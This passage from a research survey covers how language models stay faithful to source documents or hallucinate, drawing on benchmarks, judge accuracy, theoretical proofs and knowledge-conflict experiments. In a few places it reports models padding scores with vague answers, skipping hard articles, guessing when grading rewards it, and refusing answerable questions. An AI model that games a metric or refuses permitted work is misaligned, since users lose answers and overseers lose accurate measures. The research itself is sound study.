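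Summaries of conversations also contain errors that earlier categories did not separate. A summary may state a speaker's opinion as fact, as one did with a critic's view that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves. A summary may also report a possibility as an event. A judge's ruling could let students graduate even though they had failed, but a model wrote that the judge had allowed it. Other errors are faulty inferences. Three carmakers planned to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, and a summary put the total at 300,000. All three kinds of error are intrinsic in the wider sense because each misrepresents the source.

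### FaithBench: graded labels for hard cases

FaithBench's annotators marked a span as unwanted if it contradicted the article or if neither the article nor general knowledge supported it, as benign if it was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and as questionable if the classification was unclear. In a summary of the museum document, placing the Eiffel Tower in Lyon would be unwanted and placing it in Paris would be benign. "Children will enter free" might be questionable, because free entry in the document applies only to children under 12.

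*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithBench as a collection of 75 articles, each with summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its creators picked articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries. This makes FaithBench a hard test for detectors, but its error rates are a poor guide to those on ordinary articles.

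Model judges struggle to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The 2025 study gave one judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, human-labelled examples to guide its verdicts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, and guessing scores 50%. One reason for the difficulty may be that true additions are hard to separate from false ones. GPT-4o did only moderately better than chance at this in Qi and colleagues' mixed-context study.

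Language models used as judges both miss hallucinations and flag faithful responses. On RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo flagged 97.9% of the responses that contained hallucinations, but more than half of the responses it flagged were faithful. Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model, did better overall after training on the human labels. It flagged 80.7% of the responses that contained hallucinations, and 76.9% of its flags were correct.

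### FACTS Grounding and its judges

Public leaderboards rely on automatic judges instead of human labellers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google test with 1,719 prompts written by people. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include question answering, summarisation and rewriting. The designers excluded tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

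A response of any length fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own output, by an average of 3.23% in this test. The top score at launch was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the same prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It compared the old and new judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 320 responses. The published precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 of these responses faithful and 68 unfaithful, and that the judges made the following errors.

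| Judge | Version of the test | Faithful responses rejected | Unfaithful responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 3 of 252 | 58 of 68 |
| GPT-4o | First | 29 of 252 | 48 of 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 54 of 252 | 49 of 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |

The old judges accepted about three quarters of the unfaithful responses. The new judges accepted about 42% of them, but also rejected more of the faithful responses.

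Such errors can move a score a long way. Suppose that 90% of a model's responses are faithful. The old judges together accepted 88.6% of faithful responses and 76.0% of unfaithful ones, so they would give the model a score of

0.9 × 88.6 + 0.1 × 76.0 = 87.3%

The new judges accepted 78.0% and 41.9%, so the same responses would score 74.4%. The real figures are close to these. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version, and Cheng and colleagues report 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the second. The change of judges could account for the entire drop.

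By the same arithmetic, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. The calculation is rough, because judges may be harsher on some models' writing than on others'. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, which is lower than these error rates would predict even if all its responses were unfaithful. Disqualified answers may explain part of the gap.

The table below shows the second version's results for some of the 15 models. The memory column gives accuracy on a separate test of factual questions answered without documents.

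| Model | Source document | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the results suggest that greater factual knowledge does not make a model more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but scored five points lower when given a document. Each score has a margin of error of about two to three points, which reflects only the choice of prompts and not mistakes by the judges.

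### How a new test set changed the Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, runs a leaderboard for summaries. The company's own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. On the original test of 1,000 articles, the best four models had error rates of only 0.6% to 0.8%, according to a copy of the table from 12 August 2025 kept by Ecosyste.ms.

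The company introduced a harder set in late 2025, because the top models in the old table had similar scores. It has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a manual for a signal processor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

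The test had changed, while the models were no less faithful than a few months earlier. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles and for more complex ones, which suggests that short, simple documents had kept the earlier figures low. The company also changed the prompt to forbid any inference, so even a valid inference now breaks the instructions.

Part of the effect of length may arise because longer summaries have more sentences that could contain an error. The new prompt allows summaries of up to a fifth of the article's length, and a single error is enough for the whole summary to count as hallucinated. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error in each sentence, independently of the others, a four-sentence summary has a 3.9% chance of counting as hallucinated and a 30-sentence summary has a 26% chance.

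Very low rates are also hard to interpret because the detector makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of faithful summaries, a perfect summariser would have a measured error rate of 1%, which is higher than the lowest rates on the old test.

### Scoring well by saying little

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making few claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

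FACTS Grounding has the judges decide whether each response meets the request, and counts those that do not as inaccurate. In the first version, this lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The check removed only the worst cases, because a response failed only if all three judges rejected it. The judges were also much less reliable at this task than at checking whether the source supported the response.

Vectara instead leaves refusals out of the error rate and publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. In the August 2025 table, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had an error rate of 1.1% but summarised only 89.5% of the articles. If it declined the hardest ones, its error rate would have been higher on the full set. Leaving out an article's main point also does not raise a model's error rate.

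The trade-off is clearest in the HalluLens questions, which models answered from memory. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models Bang and colleagues tested, with 27% of its attempted answers wrong, against 45% for GPT-4o. But it declined to answer 57% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%. As a result, GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly and Llama 32%.

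## Mathematical arguments about why models state unsupported things

Labels do not explain why models go beyond a document, so several researchers have tried to derive these errors mathematically from how developers train and test models. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, including models not yet built. However, it cannot show that real systems meet those assumptions, and most proofs about hallucination assume that a model answers from memory.

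### Likelihood training reproduces the references

Developers usually train a summariser by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to give the reference summaries as much probability as possible. This is the same as minimising the log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each reference.

Suppose a training set contains many articles about fires, none of which says how many people were hurt, and 60% of the reference summaries add a casualty figure anyway. Let q be the probability that the model adds one. If nothing in the articles reveals which references have a figure, this choice contributes an average loss of

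loss(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

If q is the model's probability of adding a figure, the slope of the loss, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. The loss would be 2.77 for a model that rarely added a figure (q = 0.01) and infinite for one that never did. The best-fitting model therefore adds a figure 60% of the time.

The model must also choose which number to add. If half of the added figures are "two", 30% are "three" and 20% are "five", the best-fitting model produces them in the same proportions. It then matches the reference with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so most of its figures are wrong even if every reference is right.

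These rates assume sampling at a temperature of 1. If a single token decides whether a figure follows, greedy decoding would add a figure to every summary, because including one is more likely (0.6) than leaving it out (0.4). If only 40% of the references had contained a figure, greedy decoding would add none.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and headlines, and found that 35% contained facts that were not in the text. One headline said that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, although the text gave no day. Headlines with such facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

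To fix this, they trained on everything first and then ignored the examples with the highest loss. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. The new system scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary system and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the new system also generated several headlines and chose from the most probable ones, so the training change may not account for the whole gain.

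The likelihood argument applies directly to text generated from source documents. On this argument, models add unsupported content because they learn from flawed references, such as those in XSum, and a perfectly fitted model would add none if every reference were faithful. Real models fit imperfectly, and Maynez and colleagues point out that likelihood training does not necessarily reward faithfulness. The argument is weaker for current chatbots because developers train them further with rewards, and that stage doesn't require the model's probabilities to match any set of references.

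### From generating to classifying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, would make errors even if all their training text were true. The proof links writing statements to the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones.

In the sorting task, half of the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements, the theorem is

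error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities for those statements would reduce the loss.

Sorting can go wrong in two ways:

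- The model accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- The model rejects a valid statement. Every rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones among them have at most |V|/|E| in total. A calibrated model must give rejected statements about as much probability as the training distribution does, and whatever the valid ones don't use goes to errors.

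The same inequality holds for responses to prompts, including prompts that contain a source document. Whether it predicts many errors in that case depends on how hard the sorting is.

### Facts that appear once in training

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no rule predicts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied this case for models that write without a prompt. They used a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If one in five statements of people's birthdays in a sample appears only once, roughly one in five of the next such statements will give a birthday that isn't in the sample. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen, but it can't identify the correct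 ones, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to training data that includes "I don't know". Let s be the share of N training examples whose fact appears only once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question. For birthdays with s = 0.2, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or 18.9%. With a million examples it is only 7.7%, so the simple rule that the error rate is at least s applies only when the training set is very large.

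The bound on errors is zero for capital cities, which training text mentions many times. It is also low for titles of books and articles, which usually appear in several places, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the invented references come from models that store the titles poorly.

The assumption behind this bound doesn't hold when the model is given a source document. In the museum example, the length of the exhibition is an arbitrary fact, but the model can read it in the prompt and needn't have seen it in training.

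A model can still fail to use information in its prompt. A trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must be wrong at least half the time. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found the single D. These are intrinsic errors, and their rate depends on the model's design, so the bound from rare facts doesn't apply to them.

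### When a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Further training reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Suppose a model is 30% confident in an answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. In general, for a penalty of L points, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when confidence is above L/(1 + L).

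| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, despite making nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, the average scores would be −2.01 for o4-mini and −0.56 for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

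Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple fix on four models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. The models declined more often when the prompt stated a higher penalty, though not often enough. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at a penalty of 3, so they would have done better by declining every question.

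This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't establish that the marking caused it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to establishing the cause by changing the reward during training. Moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the incentive to guess is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of being right. On an open question, guessing adds little to the score unless the model has some idea of the answer. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, would score 1/365 of a point on average.

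The grading argument still applies when the prompt contains a document that lacks the answer. The museum document doesn't give the price of an adult ticket, but a test that marks answers only as right or wrong would reward a lucky guess. A test such as FACTS Grounding would give that guess no credit, because it fails any response with an unsupported claim.

### The theorem that every computable model hallucinates

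*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for every computable model, meaning any that a computer program could implement, there is a world in which it hallucinates. A world here is a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates in that world if, however long it trains, its output differs from the correct one for at least one input.

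The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. It lists all the models and all the questions, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
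| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong about the question in bold. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of every model up to that point in the list, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof defines its world based on the models' answers, so it doesn't show that a model is often wrong in the actual world. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that errors on infinitely many inputs can still be rare in use. For example, a model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many prompts, but few users would ever encounter a failure.

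### A program that copies the first sentence

A simpler objection applies to summarisation. A program that prints the first sentence of whatever document it receives is computable, and it never adds unsupported content, because everything it prints is in the document. For the museum document, it would print that a museum in Leeds will open an exhibition about the Eiffel Tower on 3 March.

The diagonal proof works by choosing a correct answer that differs from the model's output. For faithfulness, the correct answer can't be chosen freely, because the document determines which statements it supports, including its own first sentence. A document also supports many different summaries, but Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output, so an accurate paraphrase of the correct summary would be a hallucination by their definition.

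Xu and colleagues say that the theorem "is inapplicable" when a model receives outside knowledge, such as from a database. They also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, nevertheless argues from undecidable statements that faithfulness hallucinations are "an inevitable outcome". The argument is about an ideal model that answers every possible query correctly. The copying program doesn't attempt this, so it is a counterexample to the survey's conclusion.

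The program is also a poor summariser. It leaves out the length of the exhibition, the free entry for children and the history of the tower, and it gives the same reply to every question. If a later sentence corrects the first, the program misses the correction. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports a similar problem in a real model. When told not to make things up, ChatGPT-5-mini had near-perfect faithfulness on long documents in the same conditions in which it failed to find the answers, because it was refusing to answer.

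### Answers from memory and answers from a document

When the document contains everything the task requires, only the likelihood argument predicts unsupported additions, and only if the references are flawed. The grading argument matters when the document lacks the answer. The bound from rare facts and the diagonal theorem concern models that answer without a document.

Discussing their own bound, Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that models must make errors about a source document, because a developer could compare each output with the document and discard the unfaithful ones. This requires a good checker, and even strong model judges miss many unfaithful sentences. A perfect checker is impossible, since no program can decide for every pair of logical statements whether one implies the other. But a checker can reject everything it fails to verify, though it will also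 discard some valid inferences.

Later theorems mostly concern memory too. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a fact is a statement that belongs to the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces anything absent from Wikipedia. This definition is close to the newer meaning of "extrinsic". *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) assumes a finite list of random facts and a model with too little capacity to store them all, and shows that the best use of that limited space produces confident false answers. A document in the prompt supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to store.

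*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) has a broader title than its theorem supports. It defines hallucination as confidence beyond what the model's components justify, and acknowledges that an overconfident answer may still be correct.

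## Experiments that alter documents or training data to find causes

The mathematical arguments point to two causes of error when a model is given a document: training on flawed references and scoring that rewards guesses. The labelling studies suggested a third, the model's memory. To test such causes, researchers change one thing in the prompt or the training data, try to keep the rest the same, and compare error rates. The main difficulty is that changing one thing usually changes another, such as how natural a passage reads.

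### Swapping the answer in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as whom the United States fought in the First World War. They then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, for example a different place or date. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the passage and the model's memory disagree.

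| | Passage | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917" | Germany |
| Swapped | "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917" | Germany |

The main model was T5, a text generator trained on a standard question set called Natural Questions. It rarely gave the swapped answer more than half the time. It gave the old answer in up to 20% of cases, and often gave an answer that was neither. In a sample of these other answers, nearly half did not appear in the passage. For example, one passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

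Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, among responses that matched either the old name or its replacement, the share matching the old name rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest. But much of what the models remembered came from the last stage of training. For the standard model, the share was 27.1% when the answer had appeared in the question-answering training set and only 1.5% when it had not.

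Awkward passages may also have caused some of the failures. Human checkers rated 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and picked out the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91%. Researchers still use the swapped passages, called NQ-Swap, to test decoding methods.

Search systems usually supply several passages, which makes the role of memory harder to isolate. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that the model gave the old answer rather than the new one 62% to 71% of the time when they changed the answer in half the passages, but at most about 4% of the time when they changed it in all of them. In the first case, the model could have read the old answer in the unchanged passages instead of remembering it.

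### Coherent false accounts

Swapping a name in a passage can make the passage contradict itself. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a text about the US capital, the text still mentions the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore compared swapped names with false accounts written from scratch. Each of eight models first answered from memory and wrote an account supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote an account supporting a different answer. In one of these, ChatGPT called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the government's official website.

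The models, especially the closed ones, tended to keep their remembered answer when a name in the passage had been swapped, but usually abandoned it when the passage gave a coherent false account. The table shows how often three of the models kept the remembered answer on questions about people, places and works, counting only cases where they chose either that answer or the passage's.

| Accounts in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
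|---|---|---|---|
| Two against memory | 3.7% | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 15.8% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 56.8% |
| Two for memory | 99.8% | 99.8% | 89.5% |

Xie and colleagues describe the preference for remembered answers as confirmation bias. GPT-4 fits this description, since it kept its answer half the time when opposing accounts outnumbered supporting ones two to one. ChatGPT fits it less well, since it chose the opposing account more often than its own answer when there was one account on each side, though it kept its own answer 63.3% of the time when there were two on each side. The order of the accounts also strongly affected some models. PaLM 2 kept its answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting account came first and 72.2% when it came second.

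The experiment shows that the way a conflict is written can reverse the result. It does not show that coherence alone is responsible, because the false accounts also repeated the wrong answer and gave reasons for it, which a swapped name does not do. Huang, reviewing later work, also concludes that a model's measured preference for its memory or for the document depends on how the researchers constructed the conflict.

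Invented facts are a useful control because the model has no memory of them. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) compares passages that agree with the model's memory, contradict it, or describe imaginary things. When the passages only raise the answer as a hypothesis, for example, the model should decline to answer in all three cases. If, compared with the imaginary case, it declines less often when memory agrees with the hypothesis and more often when memory contradicts it, memory is affecting how it reads.

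### Errors in both directions

If every passage in a test were false, a model could pass by ignoring them all. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, also included cases in which the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, then altered the answers in the passages by amounts ranging from slight to absurd.

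| Model | Followed a wrong passage when memory was right | Kept a wrong answer when the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Wu and colleagues count an answer that follows a wrong passage as an error, although it is faithful to the passage. If faithfulness is the standard, the errors are the answers that depart from the passage. GPT-4o gave such answers in about 10% of cases when the passage was right and its own memory was wrong, and in about 39% when the passage was wrong and its memory was right.

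The size of the alteration affected whether GPT-4o used the figure in the passage. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, it answered 20 mg from memory, although the correct figure was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when given a passage with the correct figure, and 45 mg when the figure was altered to 45 mg. When the figure was altered to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. A specific memory or a general sense of plausible doses could explain this equally well.

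Models also followed the passage less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. In the subject with the strongest effect, each 10-point rise in that probability lowered how often they followed it by about 4.5 points. GPT-4 also relied on the passage less when the prompt told it to use reasonable judgment than when the prompt told it to stick strictly to the text.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, but conflict still affects newer ones, as Sun and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

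### Passages that contradict common sense or each other

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 on three kinds of passage: counterfactual, inconsistent and unanswerable. Every prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the passage.

The counterfactual passages supported wrong answers to school science questions. One question asked for the best explanation of why a tree branch floats, after a passage claiming that wood is magnetic. Without a passage, GPT-4o chose the true answers 96.3% of the time, but with one it chose the passage's answers only 47.5% of the time. On a sample, people chose the passage's answers 95% of the time. Using mild sampling instead of greedy decoding made little difference. However, a question asking for the best explanation can also be read as asking for a true one, so some of the gap may come from competing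 instructions.

The inconsistent test gave the model two documents with different answers and told it to reply "conflict" if they disagreed. GPT-4 models were right about 89% of the time, and the small Phi-3 models about 6%. Most models could answer from the altered document when they saw it alone, so they mainly had trouble handling the disagreement. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to prompts with ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

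### Passages that lack the answer

For FaithEval's unanswerable test, Ming and colleagues removed the evidence for the answer but left the rest of the passage on topic. For example, a passage might give commuting figures for 2015 when the question asks about 2009. The prompt told the model to reply "unknown" if the passage had no answer. Every model scored lower than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% correct on the original questions to 7.4% on the unanswerable ones. *Thomson* includes FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tests because lawyers also work with incomplete and contradictory case files.

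Asking for an explanation raised scores, but the best model still reached only 71.8%. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the model was not reasoning its way to the answer in the usual sense. Longer replies also gave the model more chances to use a phrase that counted as "unknown".

Ordinary test sets contain many unanswerable cases too. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a passage sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be constructed from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but the passage becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition to 115 difficult examples with 93% accuracy. It labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of a sample from MuSiQue, a set of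 questions that require several facts.

Joren and colleagues sorted existing questions by whether the accompanying passage was sufficient to answer them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 answered well when the passage was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of declining when it was not. Leading models were still right in 35% to 62% of the insufficient cases, so a rule that blocked all such answers would discard many correct ones. The researchers did not change the passages, so the questions with insufficient passages may simply have been harder.

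Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, rule out that explanation by asking the same question twice, once with the key evidence and once without it. They told models to answer only from the passage and otherwise say "I don't know". They tested 27 models with published weights, 12 of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 39 configurations. By their published averages, 34 of the 39 answered when the evidence was missing more often than they declined when it was present. The table shows results for some of the newer models.

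| Model | Answered without evidence | Declined despite evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The problem therefore persists in open models from 2026, and progress is uneven. Gemma 4 31B answered without evidence less often than the older Gemma 2 27B (23.0% against 34.1%). With reasoning, Qwen3.6 27B did so about as often as Qwen3 32B, at about 56% each. The study did not include the leading closed models.

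Of the 12 models that could run with or without written reasoning, 10 answered without evidence more frequently when they used it, often by 20 points or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training rewards for correct answers may be responsible, since they often count "I don't know" as a failure. This repeats the argument about grading, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it. Memory also contributes, since every model sometimes gave the correct answer after the evidence was removed, and in most families the larger models did so more often.

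### Position and length

The position of information in a document may affect how faithfully a model summarises it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 summarise long papers and collections of articles. The summaries tended to be most faithful to the beginning and end of the input and least faithful to the middle, although some models favoured only the beginning.

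The middle of a scientific paper may be harder to summarise, so the researchers also rearranged the documents. Summaries were less faithful when the most important documents were in the middle, which supports position as a cause. Adding more documents made summaries less faithful up to a certain length, after which faithfulness rose again as the models concentrated on the end of the input.

A judge that is also sensitive to document order could produce a false position effect. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check summaries written by other systems, changing only the order of the documents changed its balanced accuracy by up to 7.8 points. For the main experiment, they used a smaller checker that compared the summary with each document separately, so order could not affect its judgments. But this checker's balanced accuracy was only about 63%, so the size of the position effect is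 uncertain.

Telling the model to focus on a particular part of the input helped moderately. Summarising the parts separately and merging the results reduced faithfulness, as did updating a summary one part at a time.

More text can also lower accuracy by adding distractors, which are passages that look relevant but lack the answer. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the correct one, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.3% and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%.

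Results on newer models give clearer evidence for an effect of document length than for an effect of a fact's position. Longer articles led to more hallucinations on Vectara's 2025 leaderboard, but they also differed from shorter ones in subject and complexity. A model that misses a fact in the middle of a document may refuse to answer rather than invent one, as ChatGPT-5-mini did in *Not All Needles Are Found*.

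### Changing the training data

Experiments on training data can test whether models learn to make unsupported statements. For summaries, the most direct test described so far is Kang and Hashimoto's headline experiment, in which ignoring the training examples with the highest loss seemed to make the output more faithful.

Longpre and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. They trained T5 with passages of varying relevance, then tested it on passages in which the answer had been replaced with a different one. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more often the model answered from memory. When training rewards output that the source doesn't support, as it did here and with XSum's references, the model learns that it can ignore the source.

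Adding swapped passages to the training set cut the old answer's share from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers were new to the model, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. The model had presumably been answering some of the training questions correctly from memory.

Zhang and colleagues trained recent models to answer when the passage contained the evidence and decline when it did not. The questions were either single-hop, which need one fact, or multi-hop, which need several. In two of the training sets, every question of one type came with a passage containing the evidence, and every question of the other type came with a passage lacking it. A third set included every question with both kinds of passage. The table shows error rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

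| Training set | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: declined despite evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: declined despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Evidence only for multi-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Evidence only for single-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

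When trained on the mismatched sets, the model learned to answer one type of question and decline the other, largely regardless of the evidence. The second model in the table would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only single-hop questions without evidence. Training on both versions greatly reduced unsupported answers but led to a few more refusals.

A higher proportion of examples with evidence led to more unsupported answers, while a higher proportion without it led to more needless refusals. Joren and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a Mistral model to decline to answer. The model declined more often but gave fewer correct answers.

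## Trials of context-aware decoding

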